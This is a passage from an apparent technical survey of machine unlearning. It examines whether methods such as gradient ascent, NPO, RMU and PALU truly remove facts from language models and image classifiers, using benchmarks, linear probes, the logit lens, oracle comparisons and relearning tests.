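No method reached 0.8 on both measures, though even that score would allow a method to lose a fifth of everything else, which is a lot for deleting one fact. A fourth method, which adjusts the probabilities as the model writes and leaves the original weights unchanged, did much worse. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little loss of accuracy, so the hard part was blocking the derivations. In a later version of the benchmark, which adds one-step deductions about real facts, methods again either left the target derivable or removed too much.

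It is unclear whether any of these methods followed the logical connections. At a recall above 0.8, gradient ascent kept more than 80% of the biographical facts in the Llama models but only about 60% of the family relations. If it had destroyed 40% of the family relations at random, along with the target, the chance of losing at least one premise in the example with Anna, Ben and Clara would be $1-0.6^2=0.64$, and the average recall would be $0.64\times1+0.36\times0.5=0.82$. The comparison is rough because most targets in the benchmark need more deletions than this, but it shows that indiscriminate damage to similar facts can produce a fairly high recall. The experiments used no retain loss, which makes such damage more likely.

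The larger models scored about 0.1 better than the smaller ones on most measures. The researchers suggest that larger models capture the relations between facts better, so unlearning one fact also removes related facts. They did not test this explanation.

Eval-DU also measures what can be deduced from a model's facts using the rules, even if the model wouldn't make the deduction itself. A small model, for example, might know both premises and never combine them. The benchmark is therefore a good test of whether information remains, but a poor guide to how often the model would reveal it.

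### Facts that other facts merely suggest

Few facts follow from others with certainty. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company's chief executive. A model that no longer names the chief executive may still know that a certain person oversees operations, attends board meetings and signs executive decisions. Together, these facts strongly suggest that this person is the chief executive, but they don't prove it. The example resembles the cousin's letters, except that here the documents may also state the fact outright.

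To find such evidence, Wei and colleagues use the unlearned model to build a network of related facts. They start from the person or thing that the target fact describes, take candidate facts about it from a public database such as Wikidata, and ask the model whether each is true, allowing the answers "Yes", "No" and "Unknown". They adjust the model's probabilities to better reflect how often it is right, then compute the entropy $H$ of the three answers in bits. They keep a fact if the model chooses "Yes" and $H$ is at most 1. They then repeat the process from each new person or thing, up to a fixed number of steps.

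The entropy threshold of 1 is generous. A model that gives 55% to "Yes" and 45% to "No" has an entropy of 0.99, so the fact counts as known. The threshold is also stricter when doubt is spread over more answers. A model that gives 70% to "Yes" and 15% to each of the other two answers has an entropy of 1.18, so the fact doesn't count as known, even though this model gives "Yes" a higher probability.

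A more powerful language model then acts as an adversary. It reads the collected facts and judges how strongly they support the target. If $G$ is the network of facts that the unlearned model still holds, $e$ the target and $f$ the judge's score, unlearning meets the standard $\gamma$ when

$$f(G,e)\le\gamma.$$

An ordinary test that only asks about $e$ is the special case where $G$ contains nothing else.

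Wei and colleagues found that related facts could substantially weaken unlearning even when the target seemed to have disappeared. Knowledge held with low confidence could also do this. This suggests that such knowledge can still be harmful after unlearning, because an adversary can combine several clues even when the model's confidence in each one is low.

However, the judge may also draw on its own knowledge. In another of the paper's examples, a model has unlearned that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that it has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Any strong language model used as the judge has already learned that Mount Fuji is a volcano, so it might rate the evidence as more convincing. The researchers designed the prompts carefully and found that the judge's decisions agreed closely with those of human experts, which reduces this concern.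 But the experts probably also knew that Mount Fuji is a volcano, so they may have had the same bias.

### Questions that use the unlearned fact

Other tests check whether the model can still use the unlearned fact to answer another question, rather than whether retained facts imply it. In the two-weight example, this meant asking which river flows past the cousin's city instead of asking for the city itself.

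Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, compared 13 existing unlearning methods on TOFU, on questions about the Harry Potter books, and on ZsRE, a set of questions about real facts. The ZsRE tests include three kinds of question related to those in the forget set. For "Who is the son of Prince Charles?", whose answer is Prince William, these are a question that reverses the relation (who is William's father?), one that uses Charles's full name, Charles Philip Arthur George, and one that takes an extra step to answer (when is the birthday of Charles's son?).

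The table gives Llama2-7B's F1 scores out of 100. F1 measures how well the words of the model's answer match those of the correct answer. The oracle here is a model fine-tuned only on the retain set.

| Method | Reversed relation | Different name | One step further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 50.1 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 83.5 | 92.4 | 98.3 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 89.0 | 93.3 | 91.1 |
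| Refusal training | 81.3 | 96.5 | 98.1 |
| NPO | 84.3 | 92.2 | 98.8 |
| Task vectors | 95.7 | 84.9 | 98.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 84.9 | 63.9 | 80.5 |

All of the output-based methods left the models scoring far above the oracle. The oracle scored about 50, probably in part because Llama2-7B already knew some of these facts from pretraining. Its results for the first two tests are identical to the last digit, which may be a copying error.

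These results are weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than they seem, because the unlearning was light. Wang and colleagues adjusted the learning rates so that each method left the model with similar general ability. When they used gradient ascent to remove ten authors in the TOFU dataset, the model still gave the original answers an average probability of 83%, compared with 15% for the oracle. On reworded questions, the figures were 60% and 12%. A model that can still answer the original question will also be able to answer questions that depend on it. The experiments show that unlearning failed, but they don't show that related knowledge remains after the fact itself is removed.

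Wang and colleagues also proposed PERMU, an output-based method that gives the model a better training target than gradient ascent does. They add random noise to the internal representation of the subject's name so the model can't identify who the question is about. Its predictions then resemble those of a model that never learned about that person. They subtract a tenth of the original predictions from these and train the model to match the result. On the questions that go one step further, this lowered the F1 score to 83.7, still well above the oracle's 49.0.

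Qian and colleagues tested a wider range of multi-step questions in August 2026. They took pairs and groups of facts from the Harry Potter books and from MQuAKE, a dataset of real-world facts, and had GPT-4o write questions that rely on an unlearned fact without mentioning it. For example, if the model has unlearned that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, it is asked on which continent he held citizenship.

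They measured forget quality as

$$100\times\left(1-\frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}\right).$$

A score of 100 means the model lost every correct answer, and a negative score means it answered more questions correctly than before. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first four methods are output-based. PALU, the method from *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, flattens the probabilities of the most likely tokens at the start of an answer. RMU acts on the model's activations, and attention shifting changes which words the model attends to.

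| Question type | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vectors | PALU | RMU | Attention shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72.0 | 71.9 | 59.0 | 21.0 | 22.0 | 5.8 |
| Chain of two facts | 82.8 | 60.6 | 63.5 | 11.3 | 33.0 | −16.3 |
| General rule applied to a case | 76.7 | 63.0 | 52.7 | −26.0 | 6.8 | −54.8 |
| Same thing under another name | 69.1 | 59.9 | 39.8 | 76.0 | 81.6 | 61.5 |
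| Several conditions met at once | 74.7 | 44.3 | 69.4 | 80.6 | 87.9 | 72.5 |
| Elimination of alternatives | 33.3 | 31.4 | 34.9 | 78.6 | 81.3 | 71.0 |
| Reasoning back from a false consequence | 88.6 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.6 | 10.6 | −43.9 |

Questions answered by elimination were one of the two hardest kinds of multi-step question for gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors to suppress on all three models that Qian and colleagues tested. On the Llama model, PALU was least effective on questions that used general rules or chains, and attention shifting was least effective on those that used general rules or reasoning backwards. Whether a method is output-based or representation-based does not explain this pattern, because PALU, which is output-based, behaved more like the representation-based RMU than like gradient ascent.

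A model that has lost a fact should also fail at a chain that depends on it, and damage to the second fact in the chain can only make failure more likely. Gradient ascent fits this expectation, with a forget quality of 82.8 for chains and 72.0 for direct questions. NPO doesn't, with 60.6 for chains and 71.9 for direct questions. Some of the knowledge behind those chains evidently remained available when the direct answer did not. In terms of the two-weight example, NPO may have changed mainly the readout and left more of the feature intact.

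Multi-step questions did not always reveal more. Averaged over the six types, gradient ascent scored 70.9, nearly the same as on direct questions, but NPO scored only 47.7 and task vectors 48.0. On the largest model, Qwen3-32B, gradient ascent averaged 28.4 on multi-step questions and 17.6 on direct ones. The lower score on direct questions means they revealed more of what remained. Qian and colleagues also found that simple recovery attacks usually brought back answers to multi-step questions more often than to direct ones.

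A model can sometimes answer these questions correctly even if it no longer retains the forgotten fact. It could guess from a French-sounding name that someone was a citizen of a European country, and a question that rules out alternatives may leave few plausible answers. Qian and colleagues could not measure how often this happens because they had no oracle. Their models had learned the facts during pretraining, so producing an oracle would have meant pretraining a model of up to 32 billion weights again without those facts.

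### Reasoning written out before the answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer, which makes it easier for them to combine facts. If asked who Clara's grandmother is, such a model might write that Ben is Clara's father and Anna is Ben's mother, conclude that Anna is the grandmother, and then answer "I don't know". A test that checks only the final answer would count this as successful unlearning.

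Output-based unlearning can easily lead to this outcome. If the forget set contains only questions and short answers, the loss never applies to an answer that follows several lines of reasoning. Training might teach the model to avoid the name "Anna" directly after the question, but not after it has written out both premises. Refusal training has a similar weakness because it mainly affects how a reply begins.

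*Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a way to check the reasoning itself in models that handle both images and text. Another language model checks whether each step implies or refers to the forgotten information, even indirectly or in other words. Reasoning information leakage is the share of steps that do. A second measure tests whether the model's reasoning about other subjects is still valid and based on evidence, because a model that can no longer reason would also leak very little.

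The first measure is hard to apply to the family example. The step "Ben is Clara's father" states a fact the developer wanted to keep, but is also half of the argument for the fact the developer wanted to remove. Whether to count it as leakage depends on what unlearning is supposed to achieve.

### Correlated features in tables

The same problem arises in much simpler models that make predictions from the columns of a table. To stop a lender's model from using a customer's neighbourhood, for instance, someone might retrain it without that column. If income varies with neighbourhood, the new model can recover much of the missing information from income.

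A linear model makes the size of this effect easy to calculate. Let $x_1$ be a measure of the neighbourhood's wealth and $x_2$ the customer's income, both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let $\rho$ be their correlation, and suppose each one's average value changes in a straight line with the other. If the original model predicts $ax_1+bx_2$, the best linear model without $x_1$ predicts

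$$(b+a\rho)\,x_2.$$

Among customers from a neighbourhood with wealth $x_1$, the average prediction was originally $(a+b\rho)x_1$. After retraining it is

$$(a\rho^2+b\rho)\,x_1.$$

Deleting the column reduces its contribution from $a$ to $a\rho^2$. If the correlation is 0.8, 64% of the contribution remains, compared with only 9% if the correlation is 0.3. An unwanted feature is therefore much easier to remove when no other column is strongly correlated with it.

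This calculation concerns retraining without a feature, not output-based unlearning. The retrained model never saw the neighbourhood column, but its predictions still depend on where people live. It is also the oracle, the model that an unlearned model is meant to match. If an unlearned model matched it exactly, neighbourhood would still have most of its old influence through income.

### Whether a fact that the oracle can derive should disappear

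This raises an objection to many of the tests. An oracle trained on the family record without the statement that Anna is Clara's grandmother may still be able to derive that fact, because both premises remain in the record. If it can, it seems strange to criticize an unlearned model for doing the same.

The answer depends on whether the developer wants to remove the influence of certain examples or the knowledge itself. Triantafillou and colleagues call the first goal "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for the second, which is broader. The two goals lead to different answers for the family record.

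If the training data stated that Anna is Clara's grandmother, and the forget set contains only that statement, untraining should leave the model able to derive it. Pushing the probability of "Anna" close to zero would be a mistake, since the oracle might give that answer a high probability. The model would then correctly name Clara's father and his mother but almost never name Anna as Clara's grandmother. Under the broader goal, however, unlearning has failed as long as the model can still derive that fact.

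The case of indirectly learned knowledge is stranger. Suppose the training data never stated that Anna is Clara's grandmother, and the developer writes out the fact in order to unlearn it. If $D$ is the original training data and $D_F$ contains only the new statement, then $D\setminus D_F=D$, so

$$A(D\setminus D_F)=A(D).$$

The original model is already correctly untrained, because none of its knowledge came from the statement in the forget set. Any change would move it away from the oracle. The assumption that output-based unlearning erases inferred knowledge therefore makes sense only under the developer's broader goal of removing the knowledge whatever its source.

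If the developer also puts the premise "Ben is Clara's father" in the forget set, the two goals coincide. An oracle trained without that premise can no longer derive Anna's relationship to Clara, unless other facts in the record imply it. The same is true if the forget set includes all the letters that hint at where the cousin lives, though finding every such clue is difficult.

Not all of the published tests depend on the broader goal. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models scored above 90 where the oracle scored about 49, so most of the knowledge they retained counts as a failure under either goal. Eval-DU counts every possible derivation as a failure, so it doesn't show how often an oracle could make the same one. Wei and colleagues' definition could work for either goal. A developer who wanted untraining could set $\gamma$ to the score an oracle receives from the same judge, while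 one who wanted the knowledge gone would set it near the score of a guess.

Copyright and privacy requests often fit the narrower goal better. A publisher who asks for a book's removal has a claim to its text, but not to every fact that also appears in newspapers. *DUSK* (2026) is a benchmark that tests this distinction using documents that share some facts and also contain facts of their own. A successful method should remove information found only in the forgotten documents and keep information that the others also contain. The nine methods in the study often removed the surface text, but either erased shared facts or failed to fully remove the unique ones.

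Deep unlearning can also harm people who did not request it. To hide Anna's relationship to Clara, the model must forget who Ben's mother is or who Clara's father is, and there is no logical reason to prefer one over the other. Someone who asks about Ben would then get a worse answer because of a request about Anna.

The narrower goal is much less useful for dangerous knowledge, because removing the documents that state a method for making a weapon won't protect anyone if the model can work out the method from chemistry textbooks. Preventing that may require deleting ordinary chemistry that students need. A model that reasons better can also derive the method from fewer and less closely related facts, so deleting enough to stop a weak model may not stop a stronger one.

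## Measurements inside the model after unlearning

Questioning a model can only reveal knowledge that still affects its answers. If unlearning weakens a readout but leaves its latent feature intact, as the two-weight example predicts for some facts, the knowledge should still be present in the activations.

### How to read a model's activations

To build a linear probe, researchers freeze the model, run labelled examples through it and record the activations $h$ at one layer. They then train a new set of weights to predict the label from $h$ alone. The probe scores each label $k$ as $w_k\cdot h+b_k$ and predicts the label with the highest score. If the probe does well on new examples, a single layer of weights is enough to distinguish the labels from the activations.

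The nearest-class-centre test needs labels but no training. Researchers average the activations of all the examples with label $k$ to get a centre $\mu_k$, then assign each new example to the closest centre. The squared distance is

$$\|h-\mu_k\|^2=\|h\|^2-2\mu_k\cdot h+\|\mu_k\|^2.$$

The first term is the same for every class, so the closest centre is the one with the highest value of $\mu_k\cdot h-\tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu_k\|^2$. The test is therefore a linear probe that uses the class centres as its weights, so the weights don't need to be trained. A good score means that examples of the same class still form a cluster.

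A language model multiplies the activations of its last layer by a matrix to get a score for each token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer, as if the model ended there. It uses no labelled examples, so it can't learn the answer from them as a probe can. But an earlier layer may hold information in a form that this matrix doesn't convert into high scores for the right tokens, so failing to find the information with the logit lens is only weak evidence that it is absent.

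A positive probe result shows that the model's activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe might detect whether a prompt has an odd or even number of words, even if that never affects the model's answer. A probe also learns from the labels it is trained on. If it trains on thousands of labelled pictures of aeroplanes, it may learn to recognize aeroplanes from features that the network developed for birds and ships.

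The best check is to run the same probe on an oracle, a model that was never trained on the forgotten examples. The probe must be more accurate on the unlearned model than on the oracle for its result to be evidence that unlearning left something of those examples behind.

### Probes on image classifiers

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* includes this check. The researchers trained image networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 200 classes of pictures, and then made the networks unlearn whole classes. They trained the probes on all the classes, including the forgotten ones.

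In one run, a network unlearned aeroplanes by training on random labels. Its accuracy on aeroplanes fell to nearly zero within the first few iterations, while the accuracy of the probe and the nearest-centre test stayed high throughout.

The next table gives the percentage of pictures from the forgotten class that each test classified correctly, averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, each forgotten in turn. All five methods compute their losses from the network's outputs. SalUn is random labelling that changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set. SCRUB trains the network away from its original predictions on the forget set and towards them on the retain set. UNSIR trains on noise designed to damage the forgotten class, then repairs performance on the other classes. NegGrad+ is another name for gradient difference.

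| Network | Output | Linear probe | Nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Oracle | 0.0 | 77.4 | 47.1 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 92.5 | 80.3 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 92.6 | 93.7 |
| UNSIR | 0.5 | 85.3 | 62.7 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 74.8 | 55.3 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 67.1 | 52.0 |

After random labelling, the probe still scored 92.5% on the class to be forgotten, less than two points below its score before unlearning. Only about 15 of those points are evidence of failed unlearning, because the probe reached 77.4% on the oracle, which had never seen the class. The features the oracle had learned from the other nine classes were good enough for a new readout to recognize the tenth. For SCRUB and NegGrad+, the probe scored lower than on the oracle and so gives no such evidence, although the nearest-centre test still scored slightly higher on both than on the oracle.

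How well the oracle does depends on what else leaves the training data.

| Classes forgotten | Oracle, probe | Oracle, nearest centre | Random labels, probe | Random labels, nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 77.4 | 47.1 | 92.5 | 80.3 |
| 3 of 10 | 67.3 | 37.1 | 90.3 | 73.2 |
| 1 of 100 | 85.2 | 70.4 | 79.0 | 87.2 |
| 10 of 100 | 60.9 | 43.2 | 72.1 | 62.2 |
| 1 of 200 | 46.4 | 71.2 | 58.0 | 69.2 |
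| 20 of 200 | 30.4 | 44.3 | 57.8 | 42.7 |

When the networks forgot a single CIFAR-100 class, the oracle's probe scored 85.2%, higher than the original network's 75.0%. These scores count only pictures of the forgotten class, so a probe that predicts that class too often scores high, which may explain why the oracle's score was higher. When the networks forgot ten classes that made up two whole groups of related classes, the oracle's probe fell to 60.9%. One likely reason is that no closely related classes remained to train useful features.

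The 27-point gap between the two probes in the last row is probably too large. The nearest-centre test is also a linear readout and got 44.3% from the oracle, so the trained probe must have missed some information. If we take the better test for each network, the gap is 13.5 points. By the same comparison, random labelling left clearly more information than the oracle had in four of the six settings, and about the same amount in the two where the networks forgot one class of 100 or 200.

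The researchers also froze every feature and changed only the last layer during unlearning. With random labels on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 0.0% on the forgotten class and 93.4% on the others, compared with 92.9% on the others when they trained the whole network. Unlearning can therefore achieve a perfect score on the outputs without changing the features.

They also derived what the last layer should do in this case. Suppose that the activations for each class sit exactly at its centre $\mu_k$, that the centres are evenly spread, and that unlearning doesn't move them. Gradient difference with a penalty on large weights then leads to

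$$w_k=-(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k,\qquad 0<\gamma<1,$$

for the forgotten class, so its readout points directly away from the pictures it used to recognize. In the real networks, too, the forgotten class's readout moved away from its centre while the other readouts stayed close to theirs. The derivation assumes that the features don't move, however, so it can't explain why they mostly stay put when the whole network is free to change.

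The proposed remedy removes this option by setting every readout to its class centre and freezing it at the start of each pass through the data, so that forgetting has to happen in the features. Combining the remedy with UNSIR on CIFAR-10 brought the probe down to 31.2% and kept accuracy on the other classes at 91.8%. The researchers claim that such combinations consistently bring the probe below the oracle's level, but their results include an exception. Combining the remedy with random labels left the probe at 85.7%, and the network still recognized 80.7% of the pictures it was meant to forget.

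The probe score of 31.2% is also far below the 77.4% of the oracle, which never saw the class, so the network has become unusually bad at representing these pictures. This goes too far if the goal is untraining, but it may suit a developer who wants to remove the ability altogether.

### Answers that score below chance

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a similar overshoot in a language model, Llama-3.2 (3B). They used questions about celebrities, such as which country someone is from, and stopped unlearning when accuracy on three-option questions had fallen to chance. They then used the logit lens to check at each layer whether the correct answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model without the knowledge should pass this check half the time. After unlearning with gradient difference, the model passed only about 20% of the time in layers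 18 to 27.

A score of 0.2 gives away as much as a score of 0.8, because anyone who picks the answer with the lower probability will be right 80% of the time. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, the comparison gives

$$1-H(0.2)=1+0.2\log_2 0.2+0.8\log_2 0.8\approx 0.28$$

bits of information about which is correct. This quantity is zero only at a score of 0.5. Under Deeb and Roger's definition, which counts a fact as removed only if the weights carry no information about it, pushing the right answer below the wrong ones is a failure.

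The choice of questions may have lowered the score. For their relearning tests, Yang and colleagues kept only the questions that the unlearned model had answered wrongly. If they did the same here, that alone would bring the score below 0.5. But their own unlearning method scored about 0.5 on the same check, so selection is probably not the main cause. They did not compare either result with an oracle.

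To find out how the model hides an answer, they estimated how much each neuron supports it. A neuron here is any single number in the activations of the model's attention and feed-forward parts. For a neuron with value $h_i$, the influence on the probability of answer $y$ is

$$A_i=h_i\,\frac{\partial P_\theta(y|x)}{\partial h_i}.$$

Neuron $i$ raises the probability when $A_i$ is positive and lowers it when $A_i$ is negative. Removing a fact should shrink the positive influences. But for most of the methods they tried, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, the negative influences grew by more than the positive ones shrank. They call the neurons that produce this added negative influence "spurious unlearning neurons". Something similar happened in the toy network of Samanta and colleagues, where lowering a single bias cancelled a feature that still raised its own score.

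After gradient difference, support for the right answer fell only in the last layers. The new opposition to that answer appeared mainly in the parts of the attention mechanism that determine which earlier words affect each word. Yang and colleagues think this opposition cuts the connections between the words that together lead the model to recall the fact. The measure is only a local estimate, because it multiplies a neuron's value by a slope, and the result may differ from the effect of switching the neuron off.

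Their remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty to the gradient-difference loss:

$$L_{\text{GradDiff}}+\lambda\sum_{i\in I^-}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in D_F}\left\|A_i^{(t)}-A_i^{(t-1)}\right\|.$$

Here $t$ counts training steps, $I^-$ is the set of neurons with negative influence, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages negative influences from growing, so the model has to lower the answer's probability by weakening the influences that support it. In practice, SSIUU computes the influences from weights instead of activations to save time. SSIUU is not purely output-based, because its loss depends on how the model produces the answer. Its accuracy on the retain set was 84.7%, compared with 81.0% for gradient difference alone, and less of the knowledge came back in relearning tests.

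### Comparing whole patterns of activations

Probes and the logit lens look for particular answers. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, instead compared all the activations of a layer before and after unlearning. They applied six output-based methods to two language models, Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B. One of their measures is the angle between the directions in which the activations vary most before and after. Another is centred kernel alignment (CKA). If each row of $X$ and $Y$ holds the activations for one input before and after unlearning, with the averages subtracted, its usual linear form is

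$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

CKA is 1 when the two patterns are the same apart from rotation and overall size, and close to 0 when they have nothing in common.

The harshest experiments applied 100 unlearning requests one after another. Gradient ascent at a low learning rate cut Yi-6B's accuracy from 78.9% to 16.8% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 14.4% on the retain set. At ten times that rate, both fell to zero. Accuracy collapsed in both cases, but CKA stayed near 1 in every layer at the low rate and dropped sharply in the deeper layers at the higher rate. Further training easily reversed only the low-rate collapse.

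Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of layers that change. A small change near the output can drastically alter the token probabilities while leaving the earlier layers almost unchanged, whereas changes spread over many layers build on each other. However, the deeper kind of collapse is not an example of good unlearning, because it also destroyed knowledge the model was meant to keep.

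CKA is also too coarse to show whether a model has lost one fact. It summarizes the broad pattern across many inputs, so a model could lose a single birthday without a visible change in CKA. An oracle trained without that birthday might also have a CKA near 1 with the original model, but Xu and colleagues had no oracle for comparison.

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, tried to isolate the part of the activations that concerns one subject. They took a question about Harry Potter, replaced the names with invented ones (Harry becomes Alex Ryden), and subtracted the activations for the second version from those for the first. They sorted the resulting difference vectors into ten batches and scaled each batch's average to length 1. If the average cosine between these ten directions is $\bar c$, the average squared distance between them is

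$$D=2-2\bar c.$$

They hypothesize that the differences point in much the same direction for every question if the model knows the subject, which makes $D$ small, and scatter if it knows nothing. They compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 about TOFU's invented authors in ten language models. $D$ was lower for Harry Potter in all ten, but the gap was large in Llama-3-8B (0.42 against 1.27) and small in Qwen2.5-14B (1.12 against 1.15).

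The two sets of questions also differ in how many names they use. The Harry Potter questions swap the same few names, which could make the difference vectors similar even in a model never trained on Harry Potter. The TOFU questions come from a collection about 200 authors, so they swap many different names. Peleg and colleagues got the same result with Star Wars, but that test also compared one fictional world with many authors. A fairer comparison would use 100 questions about a single invented person.

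They then made three models unlearn Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare. The table gives $D$ after unlearning, averaged over the three subjects. The first three methods are output-based. DPO trains the model to prefer retain-set answers to forget-set ones.

| Model | Original | Gradient ascent | DPO | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
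| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.69 (two subjects) |

If unlearning produced ignorance, $D$ should rise. DPO and NPO barely changed it, which is consistent with suppression. Gradient ascent reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones to zero in all three models, but it raised $D$ in the Llama models and lowered it in Qwen. The paper says that RMU disturbs the pattern more than gradient ascent or DPO does, but its results support this only for Qwen. In the Llama models, RMU hardly changed either $D$ or the answers, so those results are not a good test of representation-based unlearning.

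Peleg and colleagues compared such measures with four ways of recovering the knowledge across 44 or 45 unlearned models. A higher $D$ correlated with less recovery when the prompt contained five example answers (a rank correlation of −0.51). But more scattered activations, on a related measure, correlated with more recovery when the researchers added a vector to the activations to bring the subject back (+0.48). More scatter in the unsubtracted activations also correlated with more success for an attack that appends an optimized string of characters to the question (+0.45). No measure predicted the results of the fourth test, which was meant to distinguish forget-set answers from others by their probabilities.

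The results of these recovery tests are poor targets for prediction. With the example answers, models gave between three fewer and two more correct replies out of 25. The attack with appended characters never worked on the original models, which still had all their knowledge, but it worked on every question for many unlearned models, so it is doubtful that it measures hidden knowledge. The results therefore don't yet reliably distinguish suppressed knowledge from absent knowledge. Peleg and colleagues had no oracle, which they consider too expensive to train, so they used the invented authors as a stand-in for absent knowledge.

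### What carries over to indirectly learned knowledge

None of these studies tests a fact that a model had to infer. The image networks learned from labelled pictures, and many web pages state the facts about celebrities and Harry Potter.

The closest parallel is the oracle that had never seen the forgotten class. A new readout could still recognize pictures of that class using features the oracle had learned for other purposes. If language models work the same way, retained text about trams, food and time zones could preserve features that let a probe identify the cousin's city in both an unlearned model and an oracle.

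A single fact is harder to probe than a class of pictures, though. CIFAR-10 has thousands of pictures of aeroplanes to train a probe on, whereas a probe trained only on the cousin could learn to output "Lisbon" for every input. Researchers would need many facts of the same kind, such as the locations of numbered cities like City 50337. They could train a probe to predict the country from the activations for some cities, then test it on others whose names the model had unlearned. They would also have to test it on a model fine-tuned without any distances for those other cities. If the probe did better on the unlearned model than on this one, the inferred location would have survived.

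The logit-lens result suggests that unlearning could also reveal facts that a model has only partly inferred. Suppose the model gives Lisbon a probability of 0.4 and Porto and Faro 0.3 each. The developer adds the statement that the cousin lives in Lisbon to the forget set and applies gradient ascent until Lisbon is far less likely than the other two. Someone who knows that the model has undergone unlearning could then look for a suspiciously improbable answer and identify her city with more confidence than before. Unlearning would have used the explicit answer in the forget set to write into the weights what the training data only implied. Losses that aim for a particular level, such as maximum entropy or matching an oracle, should carry less of this risk than gradient ascent.

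## Relearning tests and models trained to match a perfect reference

A probe can find information that a model no longer uses, but it doesn't measure how much training the model would need to use that information again. Relearning tests measure this by comparing the unlearned model's progress with an oracle's.

An unlearned model may fail a relearning test only because the unlearning method was crude. A fairer test of output-based unlearning would start from a model whose outputs already match the perfect reference's, because a better output-based loss could not have improved that model.

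### Matching an oracle's outputs

Lee and colleagues ran this test in two settings small enough for them to train an oracle. In the language setting, they trained the original model, which had 100 million weights, on two billion tokens, half from English web pages and half from Korean ones. They wanted the model to forget Korean but keep English. The oracle had the same design but was trained only on the English half.

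The arithmetic setting used a model with 300 million weights, trained on English text mixed with arithmetic, which was written as equations and as short word problems. The aim was to make the model forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The oracle's training data had more English text in place of the multiplication and division problems.

The researchers then trained the original model to match the oracle's output probabilities on both the forget set and the retain set. The oracle had never seen Korean and was bad at predicting it, so the original model had to become equally bad. For comparison, they trained a second student from random weights to match the same oracle. The KL divergence from the oracle fell close to zero for both students.

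Next, they trained both students and the oracle on the forget set for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens in the language setting and 2 million in the arithmetic setting. They repeated the training at ten learning rates and tracked the best result at each point in training. The student that had started as the original model quickly regained its Korean, or its multiplication and division. The student that had started from random weights learned about as slowly as the oracle. The student that had started as the original model relearned faster at every learning rate.

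Even the arithmetic oracle, which learned slowly, could solve about half of the multiplication and division problems by the end. Relearning alone is therefore not evidence that the original model had kept some knowledge, but the fact that it relearned faster than the oracle is.

### Why equal outputs can hide unequal weights

The models began relearning with nearly the same outputs and trained on the same data, so the difference in speed must come from their weights. The two students had also gone through the same kind of matching and differed only in their initial weights.

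Dolgova and colleagues showed that models with equal outputs can come apart after one step that changes only the readout. The same can happen when all the weights change. Let $f(x)$ be a model's scores for input $x$, and let $J(x)$ again describe how they respond to small changes in the weights. If a relearning step of size $\eta$ uses the example $x'$, the scores for $x$ change by about

$$\Delta f(x)\approx-\eta\,J(x)\,J(x')^\top\,\nabla\ell\big(f(x')\big),$$

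where $\nabla\ell$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the scores. This slope depends only on the outputs, so it is the same for two models that match. The matrices $J$ can still differ, because matching fixes what the outputs are but not how they will respond to further training.

In the two-weight example, $JJ^\top$ for the direct question is $u^2+m^2$. After unlearning brings the score for "Lisbon" to zero, this quantity is 3.75 in both case A, where the feature survives, and case B, where only a strong readout is left. Both models therefore relearn "Lisbon" at the same speed, although only the model in case A could still name the river before relearning.

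Fast relearning therefore shows that something useful remains in the weights, but that may not be the fact itself. In the Korean experiment, the student that relearned quickly may likewise have kept Korean grammar, or only a good internal representation of Korean characters, which the oracle's training would have done little to develop. The arithmetic result is less ambiguous because the oracle had used the same digits and similar word problems for addition and subtraction.

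The experiment is also an imperfect guide to indirectly learned knowledge, because the original model was trained directly on a billion tokens of Korean and knew the language well. The result shows that matching an oracle's outputs doesn't guarantee removal, but it doesn't rule out that output-based unlearning removes weak knowledge. Output-based unlearning almost completely removed the random birthdays that Deeb and Roger taught by fine-tuning, so the outcome can be different for shallow knowledge.

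The result of a relearning test also depends on the choice of oracle. Lee and colleagues define the oracle as a model whose training data lacks everything directly related to the unwanted capability, which leaves indirect evidence in place. Such an oracle may still infer where the cousin lives from her letters, and there would be nothing for a relearning test against it to recover.

### Recovery without the forgotten examples

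Forgotten knowledge can also return when the extra training contains none of the forgotten examples. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made small image classifiers unlearn 500 of the 5,000 aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10. They chose atypical pictures, which a classifier often gets wrong unless it has trained on them. After unlearning, accuracy on these pictures was around 50%, close to the oracle's. Further training on the retain set alone raised it to nearly 100% for several unlearning methods.

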